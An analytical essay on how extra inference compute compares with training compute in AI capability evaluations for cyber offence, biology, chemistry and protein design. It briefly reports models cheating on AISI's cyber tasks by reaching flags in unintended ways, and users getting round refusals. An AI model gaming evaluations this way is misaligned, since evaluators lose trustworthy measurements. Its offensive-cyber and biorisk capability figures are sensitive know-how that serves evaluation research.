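The 80% time horizon, $h_{80}$, is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which a model's fitted chance of success is 80%. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. An evaluator can find the horizon at a smaller token budget from the same runs by counting any success that used more tokens than that budget as a failure.

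In July, AISI compared the human time for 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. In both sets, tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. This means a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These are best treated as rough, and they rise much faster than the fitted curve, since using 1,000 times the tokens for a task 60 times as long implies an exponent of about 1.7. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because the data exclude tasks that no agent solved, some of which probably needed more tokens than the budget allowed.

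If tokens were the only limit and the exponent were 0.7 to 1.0, a twentyfold increase in the token budget would extend the horizon by a factor of 20 to 72. AISI measured much smaller increases when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six, and the horizon at the frontier went from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. So something besides the token limit stops models on longer tasks. The two measures also aren't quite comparable, since the exponent comes from the luckiest or most efficient run on each task and the horizon requires one model to succeed 80% of the time.

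### Turning tokens into months of progress

The horizon makes it possible to express a larger budget as a period of progress. An increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the frontier horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured at 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, 2.6 doublings take

$$2.6\times4.7\approx12\text{ months}$$

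A user who uses twenty times as many tokens as the evaluator would therefore get about the capability that the evaluator would measure in the best models a year later under the same token cap.

This figure depends on the doubling time used. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which would make the same increase equivalent to 21 months of progress. Progress has since accelerated. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that over the past year the doubling time was 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. AISI describes the trend at the larger budget as about 60% steeper.

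An evaluator can use the pace of progress at 2.5 million tokens to estimate when capped tests will show what a user with a larger token budget can already do. The pace at 50 million tokens shows how long ago such a user could have matched today's capped test results.

| Question | Increase in horizon | Doubling time | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is the richer user? | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 4.7 months | 12 months |
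| How far ahead is the richer user? | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months |
| How far ahead is the richer user? | 2 to 14 hours | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months |
| How long ago could the richer user do this? | 2 to 14 hours | 40 to 50 days | 4 to 5 months |

The tokens in the worked example still increase capability by the same amount, but that increase is now equivalent to between six and eight months of progress instead of a year, because progress is faster.

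Separate measurements suggest a similar inference slope. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 2.5 doublings per OOM of tokens, compared with 2.0 for AISI's example and 2.2 for its frontier estimate. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, the fivefold increase in budget was equivalent to about 10 months of progress.

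The estimates for the longest horizons are weak. In May, AISI's longest task took an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is probably an extrapolation. Only six tasks took 8 hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even under the 2.5 million cap, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI would need longer tasks to find out where such models start to fail.

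### Why months are not training compute

The worked example exchanges inference compute for calendar time. It would give a training–inference exchange rate only if frontier models differed from those of a year earlier in training compute alone. Newer models also benefit from better data and algorithms, and developers seldom disclose how much training compute they used.

Calendar time can still set a lower bound on the training equivalent. Suppose the extra tokens are worth $\Delta$ years, and frontier training compute grew by $g$ OOM per year. If the other changes helped, then training compute alone would have had to grow by more than $g\Delta$ to produce the same improvement. For a twentyfold budget, which is 1.3 OOM, this gives

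$$q\ge\frac{g\Delta}{1.3}$$

If training compute had grown fivefold per year, for example, $g$ would be 0.7. The 12-month estimate would then give a lower bound on $q$ of 0.54, and the newer estimate of six to eight months would give one of about 0.26 to 0.35. Forethought's rule of thumb of 0.7 is compatible with both bounds, but so is a much larger value. A safety margin requires an upper bound, because the evaluator most needs to know how high $q$ could be.

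The cyber results also make a constant exchange rate unlikely. AISI finds that the same increase in tokens multiplies newer models' horizons by a larger factor, so the trend across models is steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This means that the inference slope gets steeper as models improve, and the gain from a better model grows with the token budget. Both slopes in the exchange rate therefore change, and without a measurement of the training slope it is unclear whether their ratio goes up or down. A rate measured on small or old models could be wrong for new ones, even if it came from the same cyber tasks.

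### Offence and defence

Most of these tests measure attacks. RAND points out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests such as CTFs leave out how AI helps defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested both attack and defence with the same agent software and measured budgets in dollars.

Kassianik and colleagues tested offence with Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from professional CTF competitions. They tested defence with 31 questions from Boss of the SOC (BOTS) v1, a public exercise in which an analyst investigates two simulated security incidents by searching logs. The agents could also use some paid lookup services, whose cost counted towards the budget. The agents did not know their budget. Each model attempted every task three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues then replayed the finished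 runs and counted any that exceeded $0.80 as failures, which shows what the last 0.42 OOM of spending achieved. DeepSeek v4 Pro's Cybench run had a cap of $0.75, so it can't be included in this comparison.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 to full budget | Gain in log-odds | BOTS v1, $0.80 to full budget | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 0.84 | 91.3% to 93.9% | 0.38 |
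| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 0.68 | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 0.38 | 74.1% to 81.0% | 0.40 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that offensive performance improves with more compute and that defensive work does not scale the same way. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800 tool calls. In the defensive investigations, the strongest models earned nearly all their points within about 20 calls, and other agents often kept searching after they had missed the crucial piece of evidence.

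GPT-5.5 is an exception, gaining 6.9 points on defence and 2.6 on offence. Some of the pattern comes from the starting scores, since Opus 4.8 began near the top on defence and GPT-5.5 near the top on offence. Measured in log-odds, which adjust for this, GPT-5.5 gained about the same on both, while the other two models still gained clearly more on offence.

One defensive result leaves open whether more spending would help. Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash with its spending cap doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, and its score rose by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. But the agent did not spend more overall, since the whole run cost $39.29 with the higher cap and $43.50 with the lower one. A limit of 250 messages also cut off 14 of its 93 attempts.

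Memory may flatten the defensive curve further, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need a larger budget to find it. The BOTS data have been public for years, and when given only the questions, without the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%.

Poor checking is a less convincing explanation here. Agents get a hint after a wrong answer in BOTS, so they found out when they were wrong. In a real investigation nobody confirms the answer, and extra compute might then help even less. The comparison suggests that inference slopes can differ within a domain. Whether exchange rates also differ depends on the training slopes for the two kinds of work, which the experiment did not measure.

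The offensive results also show cost per success rising in one case. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the cost of its Cybench run by 61% and the number of solved challenges by 13%. Each additional success therefore cost about 4.5 times as much as the average success under the lower cap.

Refusals can hide the effect of a budget. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench attempts, so more tokens would not have changed its score of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, then 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may have changed between the runs. This is another reason to report the conditions behind a cyber score. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model.

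### From flags to defended networks

AISI and Irregular state that their results come from cyber tasks, and that whether they generalise to other domains is an important open question that needs more testing. They note that METR's results suggest the gains at high budgets may not extend even to all software engineering. There are also reasons to doubt that AISI and Irregular's results extend to every kind of cyber task.

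A flag is close to a perfect verifier, because the string is either right or wrong and a model will not find it by guessing. But a model may still obtain the flag in a way the designers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs may give a model more opportunities to cheat, in which case part of any improvement in scores from longer runs would reflect flaws in the test.

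Results can differ even between CTF tasks and ranges. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and this remained true when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. On the range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them. Still, two models that perform equally well on short tasks may not do so on long ones, so an exchange rate measured on CTFs might not apply to a complete attack.

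Real networks add defenders. The Last Ones has no security team and no penalty for setting off an alert, so an agent can keep trying until its tokens run out. Suppose instead that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure alerts the defenders with probability $\delta$ and ends the attack. The chance of ever completing the step is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\delta}$$

This has the same form as the ceiling for an imperfect verifier, because an alert ends the search in failure just as accepting a wrong answer does. With $p=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, a model would complete one step 34% of the time and five in a row 0.5% of the time. Without defenders, it would complete all five given enough attempts. A better model with $p=0.5$ would complete one step 91% of the time and five 62% of the time, and no number of retries would let the weaker model catch up. An exchange rate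 measured on an undefended range would therefore overstate how much retries help against an alert defender.

Some inference compute carries no such risk. A model can think for longer before it acts, which may raise $p$, and some parts of an attack can run entirely on the attacker's own machines. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes agents that built more than 40 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six. Heelan expects that the number of tokens a group can process will soon limit its offensive capability more than the number of hackers it employs. That is plausible for writing exploits, where a failed attempt only uses up tokens, but Heelan extends it to breaking into networks and remaining in them, where a failed attempt can also end the attacker's access.

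AISI has begun to test better-protected networks. Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. It also notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

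The newest models succeeded without a planted route, though the effect of active defenders remains untested. This result does not provide an exchange rate, because an evaluator cannot calculate a slope from one model that always fails and two that always succeed. Calculating one would require partial results, such as the number of steps GPT-5.6 Sol completed at several budgets.

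## Comparing with written questions in biology and chemistry

Evaluators test biology and chemistry mostly with written questions. A model writes an answer, and a program or another model compares it with a key or a marking scheme. Such a test takes far less compute than a 50-million-token attack on a simulated network, so evaluators could easily ask the same questions at several reasoning levels. Few have published results for several levels, and most of those results concern harmless subjects.

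### What the biology questions measure

The simplest question sets are multiple-choice exams that mostly test closed-book recall, so longer thinking adds little. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) goes beyond recall, with 322 questions, some with images, about troubleshooting virology experiments. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners seldom write down. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, published the test with the Center for AI Safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three public sets most common in developers' evaluations.

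SecureBio has built similar question sets for other kinds of knowledge. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World Class Bio has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

Models outscored experts on VCT some time ago. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on VCT, 56.2% on the molecular biology set, 64.7% on the pathogen set and 53.2% on World Class Bio. It outscored every expert who had taken the first three. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing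 Report*, published on 2 December 2026, describes mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability.

From o3 to GPT-5.5, about a year apart, the VCT score rose by 8.2 points, or 0.33 in log-odds. This rise doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that the training slope on VCT may now be shallow. If so, $q$ could be high even if longer reasoning helps only a little. Evaluators therefore most need the inference slope, which can't be estimated from SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 because they come from a single reasoning setting, "xhigh".

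World Class Bio provides some indirect evidence. GPT-5.2 Pro, which spends more compute on each answer than GPT-5.2, scored 63.2% ± 3.8, compared with 56.2% ± 0.8 for GPT-5.2. The gain is about 0.29 in log-odds, but both models refused about 16% of the questions, and the slope can't be calculated because the amount of extra compute is unknown.

### Reasoning switched on and off

The broadest comparison in biology, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), tested 27 models on eight benchmarks in molecular biology, genetics, cloning, virology and biosecurity, with ten runs on each. Prompting for a chain of thought gave no substantial gain, but the extended reasoning built into o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually helped.

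These results can be reconciled. The developers of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trained them to use long reasoning, whereas prompting is only an instruction to reason at length. Many models by then also wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so the prompt may have changed little. Part of the gain from extended reasoning is therefore due to training, as with the GPQA rate.

Justen also found that scores on some question sets, including the biology parts of MMLU and of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, had stopped rising well below 100%. The likely cause is errors in the answer keys. On such a set, neither more training nor more thinking raises the score, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't benefit from extra tokens.

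*PhageBench* (Hou, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests models on raw DNA instead of prose. Its 5,600 multiple-choice questions are about the genomes of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A model might have to tell whether a sequence comes from a phage, or which bacteria the phage infects. Hou and colleagues ran six models twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. Random guessing would score 40% on average.

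| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6% | 40.2% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-235b | 40.9% | 41.4% | +0.5 |
| LLaMA-4 | 41.4% | 42.6% | +1.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 55.9% | 56.3% | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2% | 51.0% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40.3% | 45.7% | +5.4 |

Hou and colleagues call extra computation a powerful amplifier, which seems an overstatement. The first three models are close to chance with or without it, so their results don't show how inference would help a model that could do the task. The results for GPT-5.2 are more informative. Its lead over chance grew by half, from 7.2 to 10.9 points. But the best model, Gemini-3-flash, hardly gained at all, and reasoning lowered its score on predicting the host by 2.1 points.

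The written reasoning suggests why. Gemini-3-flash correctly identified the gene that would settle a question about a phage's lifestyle, but then stated that repeated scans had not found it, although it was in the sequence. Without a tool to search the sequence, thinking for longer gave the model more chances to build on a false observation. The experiment compares only two conditions and doesn't relate scores to token counts, so it shows whether more inference raised or lowered each model's score, but not how much the score changed per token.

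### Closed and open research questions

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, tests models with different amounts of reasoning on closed and open questions. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Medallists of international science competitions wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers. The 60 Research questions are pieces of research problems that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. Each question has a 10-point marking scheme, and an answer counts as right if it earns at least 7 points. GPT-5 grades both sets at high reasoning effort.

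Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort took it from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad questions and from 18% to 25% on the Research questions. In points, the gain on open questions is 73% of the gain on closed ones. The two sets start from very different levels, though. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the gains are

$$\ln\frac{0.771}{0.229}-\ln\frac{0.675}{0.325}\approx0.48,\qquad \ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}-\ln\frac{0.18}{0.82}\approx0.42$$

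so the open questions gained 86% as much. Even that difference may not be real. The Research scores are rounded to whole percentages, and rounding alone allows a gain anywhere from 0.36 to 0.48.

For this model at least, there is little sign that longer reasoning helps less on open questions. That is somewhat surprising given how much a verifier mattered elsewhere, but here the model submits one answer and doesn't have to choose among many.

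OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the Research questions at high effort than at medium. *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced the benchmark, omits this result and summarises the comparison as longer thinking improving accuracy. GPT-5.2's 7-point gain amounts to about four of the 60 questions. Wang and colleagues averaged 30 attempts at each question, which removes most of the chance variation between runs but not the variation due to which questions are in the set. Only 40 of the questions are about biology or chemistry.

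The effect of training is even less clear, because the question writers had discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well. This lowers the scores of OpenAI's models relative to others, and it may have lowered some generations' scores more than others. GPT-5 at high effort tied with GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting on the Research questions and did better than GPT-5.1. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that two newer generations brought no improvement while more reasoning brought 7 points, which would make $q$ very large.

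*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a newer OpenAI test that tries to do without marking schemes. A model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the test checks these estimates against the results of 21 experiments that academics had carried out but not yet made public. Experimental results are as good a verifier as biology offers, but with only 21, one more right or wrong prediction would change a simple accuracy score by almost 5 percentage points.

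### Steeper gains in chemistry

The best inference slopes outside cyber come from questions about molecular structure, because a program can both generate and check them. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, wrote 816 such questions, called ChemIQ. Models worked without tools and had to give short answers, such as the name of a molecule, the product of a simple textbook reaction, or a structure that fits a set of spectra. Runcie and colleagues recorded the tokens each model used.

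| Model | Average tokens per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1,635; 7,606; 19,148 | 27.2%; 43.4%; 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 219; 905; 1,886; 4,536; 12,009; 12,906; 13,283 | 12.6%; 19.0%; 25.7%; 37.9%; 54.8%; 55.5%; 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 121; 1,356; 9,905; 11,550 | 3.4%; 20.8%; 32.2%; 35.0% |

From its lowest to its highest setting, o3-mini gained 28 points per OOM of tokens, or 1.17 in log-odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 24 points per OOM up to 12,009 tokens, or 1.23 in log-odds, so the two developers' models have nearly the same slope. Both gains are more than twice the 11.7 points per OOM that McFadyen and colleagues measured on FrontierMath, but their budgets ran from 1 to 10 million tokens, so this compares the steep early part of one curve with the late part of another.

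Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores appear to level off at the three highest budgets, mostly because the model used few extra tokens. Raising the budget fourfold, from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens, increased actual use by only 11%, because the model had overrun the smaller budget and did not use up the larger one. An evaluator who plotted scores against tokens used, rather than against the budget, would see the curve end instead of flatten.

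The slope depends on the question. o3-mini's score for working out the structures of small molecules from spectra rose from 34.8% to 73.9%. With larger, drug-like molecules and more spectra, its score rose only from 2% to 6%, although the model used 17 times as many tokens.

Reasoning hardly improves scores on other chemistry questions. Runcie and colleagues point to ChemBench, a set of 2,634 questions, 93% of them multiple choice. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 61% there, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 64%. Another group found no difference between o3-mini's scores at medium and high effort on a subset of ChemBench. On ChemIQ, the same increase in effort raised o3-mini's score by 13 points. Chemistry is evidently too broad a category to have a single inference slope, and applying the ChemIQ slope to questions about chemical facts would be about as wrong as applying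 one from mathematics.

### How refusals and grading errors distort the slopes

A model may decline to answer a question about dangerous biology, and most evaluations score a refusal as zero. Graders make mistakes too. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions refused, and as before let $s$ and $f$ be the chances that the grader accepts a right answer and a wrong one. If the model would answer correctly with probability $P$, and refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the recorded score is

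$$O=(1-\rho)\,\big[f+(s-f)P\big]$$

If $\rho$, $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model and budget, both slopes shrink by the same factor, $(1-\rho)(s-f)$, and the exchange rate $r$ does not change. A uniformly harsh grader or a wrong answer key therefore does not bias $r$, although smaller slopes are harder to measure. Errors bias $r$ when they vary with the model or the budget, and refusals vary with both.

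On SecureBio's pathogen set, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. Suppose refusals are marked wrong, and an older model refuses nothing and scores 60%, while a newer one would score 65% without refusals but refuses 35% of the questions. The newer model's recorded score is then about 42%, so the training slope and $r$ are both negative. Refusals may also rise with the inference budget if longer reasoning makes a model more likely to identify a request as risky. In that case, the measured inference slope would be too shallow, and the safety margin would be too small for a user who had found a way round the refusals.

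SecureBio corrects for this by also reporting a score for just the questions a model answered. The correction works if the refused questions are no easier or harder than the rest, but nobody can check that from the answers alone. A model that refuses a share $\rho$ and scores $a$ on the remainder could have scored anything from $(1-\rho)a$ to $(1-\rho)a+\rho$ on the full set. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% after correction and refused about 16%, so its full score could be anywhere between 48% and 64%. If GPT-5.5's 53.2% is also a corrected score, its 4.9% refusals leave a range of 51% to 56%. GPT-5.4 has the higher corrected score, but GPT-5.5 might have scored higher if both models had answered every question.

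It is also hard to decide what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 as an agent, the model sometimes declined a task and then gave much of the answer in a "safer" alternative. Excluding those runs discards real successes, but including them makes the corrected score hard to define.

Refusals also change while the weights stay the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses over time to 542 prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to answering 57%. An evaluator who ran the low inference budget one week and the high budget the next could mistake such a jump for a gain from the extra inference. An early test variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests on one hazardous benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI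 supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

The cleanest remedy is to test a version of the model without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes results for such a "railfree" version on VCT, the molecular biology set and World Class Bio. To measure an exchange rate, an evaluator would need such a version of each model compared, which in practice requires the developer's cooperation.

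Grading errors can be just as large. On ChemIQ, DeepSeek R1 often did not format its answers as instructed. Its score rose from 23.5% to 50.2% when Runcie and colleagues wrote a program to extract the intended answers. The difference is 1.19 in log-odds, slightly more than o3-mini gained per tenfold increase in tokens. The program made little difference to the other models' scores, so leaving it out would have distorted comparisons with R1.

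Some errors become more common as the budget grows. On the hardest spectra questions, o3-mini at high effort initially answered only 26 of 50 requests, and nine questions still had no answer after further tries. Runcie and colleagues suspect that the model had filled its context window. Missing answers count as wrong, so the curve looks flatter at the high-budget end than it is.

Marking schemes can err in the other direction. If longer reasoning makes a model's answers touch on more items in the scheme, a grader may accept more wrong answers. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time and the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers at high effort, up from 5% at low effort, its score rises by 4 points with no improvement in the answers. That is more than half of GPT-5.2's gain on the Research questions. Wang and colleagues found that the model grader's judgements did not differ meaningfully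 from human ones, but an evaluator would want to know whether this holds at low and high effort separately.

### Equal performance on harmless chemistry

On ChemIQ, the results for the two Gemini models would give an exchange rate if Google disclosed the models' training compute. Flash scored 20.8% with 1,356 tokens per question, and by interpolation Pro needed about 1,120 for the same score, so Flash used 1.2 times as many. At 32.2%, Flash used 9,905 tokens and Pro would have needed about 3,080, a factor of 3.2. Allowing only for sampling error in Flash's scores, the first factor is between 0.9 and 1.8 and the second between 2.6 and 4.1. Since the gap in training compute is the same in both cases, $r$ is higher at the higher score, though its value is unknown. The trade can't be measured above 35% because Flash never scored higher than that.

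*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose training compute is better known. Its benchmark has 5,111 questions about the structure of 849 molecules, and a program checks every answer. A model may have to count a feature of a molecule, identify the atoms that belong to that feature, or write down a molecule that meets a description. The 38 models included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at three effort settings. Ruiloba Portilla compared the same two models, whose training compute differs by 0.95 orders of magnitude, on other benchmarks.

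| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Advantage of the larger model in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.8% | 15.9% | 0.45 |
| Medium | 27.2% | 26.5% | −0.04 |
| High | 35.7% | 47.5% | 0.49 |

Going from low to high effort raised the log-odds by almost the same amount for both models, 1.52 for the smaller and 1.57 for the larger. That is three times the largest gain from the extra training compute at any setting.

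We can estimate a rough exchange rate by assuming that the effort settings use tokens in the same proportions as o3-mini's did on ChemIQ, where medium used 0.67 OOM more tokens than low, and high used 0.40 OOM more than medium. To match the larger model at low effort, the smaller one would need about 0.26 OOM more tokens, which is 40% of the increase from low to medium, so $r$ is about 0.3. At medium effort the two models are level, so $r$ is about zero. At high effort the smaller model does worse. It would need another 0.5 OOM to catch up if its gains continued at the same rate, which makes $r$ about 0.5.

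These figures are all well below the 1.16 that GPQA gave in tokens, so a margin taken from GPQA would be too small. Because the token counts are borrowed, the figures are little better than illustrations, and each rests on a single pair of models. Lower figures make sense, though, because a model can work out the answers from the structure it is given and needs few of the stored facts that a larger training run would add.

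Even here the rate varies with the task. When the models had to write a molecule to match a description, the smaller one did better at medium effort, 32.1% to 28.0%, but gained only 3 points at high effort while the larger one gained 26. On counting questions, the smaller model gained 11 points and the larger one 18. The kind of training also matters. Bartmann and colleagues found that further training on chemistry tasks usually made models worse than the general models they started from, partly because they became worse at following format instructions. A training slope measured on those models would be negative, even though more compute spent on another kind of training helps in the same domain.

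No comparable data seem to exist for a hazardous question set. An equal-performance curve requires scores at several reasoning levels for at least two models of known training compute, and no developer or evaluator appears to have published these for VCT or SecureBio's other sets. In Justen's comparison on VCT-style questions, longer reasoning usually helped two 2025 models, but their developers have not disclosed how much training compute they used. OpenAI has published scores at several effort levels for FrontierScience, but that set is harmless by design.

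## Comparing with molecular design and laboratory work

Unlike a written question, a newly designed molecule has no answer key. Software can still score candidates, so a model can use a lot of inference compute to search for better ones. Testing a molecule in the laboratory takes days, materials and skilled workers, and a larger token budget doesn't speed up the experiment. An exchange rate measured on Hex or mathematics might therefore suit the design stage of a project but be badly wrong for the whole project.

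### Searching with a software score

Some of the search methods behind the published rates closely resemble methods used in biology and chemistry. A genome model is trained on DNA sequences and generates new ones letter by letter, much as a language model generates text. One such model, Evo 2, can design long sequences that resemble natural genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). To steer such a model, a user can have it generate several continuations of a sequence, predict a property of each with a second program, and extend only the best ones. Widening the search takes proportionally more compute, and each candidate takes a lot of compute when the sequences are long. Even a highly optimised version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters needs at least eight H100 chips to process a million letters, and a server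 with eight of them cost $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025.

Programs that plan chemical syntheses work backwards from the molecule a chemist wants. They propose reactions that could produce it, then reactions that could produce each ingredient, until every branch ends in something a supplier sells. The result is a search tree like the one in Hex, and with more compute the program can explore more routes. But an agent playing Hex has the exact rules, while a synthesis planner has to predict which reactions will work. If each step of a ten-step route has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole route has only about a 35% chance of working, even though the software counts it as complete.

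In both cases the score only estimates how a candidate would really perform, and a large enough search will find candidates for which the estimate is wrong. Suppose an error in the software gives one candidate in 1,000 a higher score than any candidate that really works. A search over 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including one of these. The chance is 10% with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and close to 100% with 10,000. The best score keeps rising as the search grows, but beyond some point the top-scoring candidate becomes less likely to work.

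An exchange rate measured on the score can therefore be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI built a small model for protein engineering, GPT-4b micro, with the company Retro Biosciences. Larger models trained on more data made predictable gains on computer-based protein tests, and longer prompts, which use more inference compute, kept improving the output up to 64,000 tokens. With some care, one could derive an exchange rate from those two trends. But OpenAI calls such tests "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. So it screened the model's suggestions in the laboratory, and over 30% did better than the natural protein.

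### Hit rates in the laboratory

Protein binders provide the best public data on how well molecular designs work when made and tested in the laboratory. Binders are proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, and they are useful in drugs and diagnostic tests. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code, with evidence of binding across five targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. It reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design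 model, reported 19%.

On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, GPT-6.2's three-dimensional designs scored only slightly lower than RFdiffusion's, a smaller gap than in the binder experiment. The two tests pose different design problems, so this is only a hint that the software score overstates the model's ability.

Hit rates also depend heavily on how much of the problem is already solved. When OpenAI's models only had to write new sequences for parts of antibodies with known targets, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) bound (70%), as did 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%). These rates are weak evidence of how often the models could design a binder from scratch.

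None of these figures shows what more inference compute would have achieved. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, comes closer to showing this. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, worked as agents with open-source design software. They researched each target, decided where a binder should attach, generated and scored candidates, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design without knowing its rank. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

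Mythos Preview worked under two budgets. In one campaign it had 48 hours and $50,000 of computing for 14 targets at once, or about $3,600 per target. In the others it had 24 hours and $10,000 for a single target. On the 13 targets the two formats shared, the hit rate was 26.7% with the smaller budget per target and 36.7% with the larger. The larger budget was 2.8 times the smaller, a difference of 0.45 OOM, so the hit rate rose by 22 percentage points per OOM of spending, or 1.04 in log-odds. This is a little below the log-odds slopes of about 1.2 per OOM of tokens on ChemIQ's questions about molecular structure.

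The resemblance may be a coincidence. The larger budget came with a session devoted to one target, and Shanehsazzadeh cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Each campaign also ran only once. The money paid for cloud chips to run the specialised design software, not for Claude's tokens, so an evaluator who compared token budgets would have missed this spending. It is also unclear whether an exchange rate here should count the training compute of the language model or that of the dozen or so smaller models it was operating.

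The training slope is also missing. In the 14-target format, Mythos Preview produced 104 binders from 390 designs and Opus 4.8 produced 88, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, and a slope can't be calculated without their training compute.

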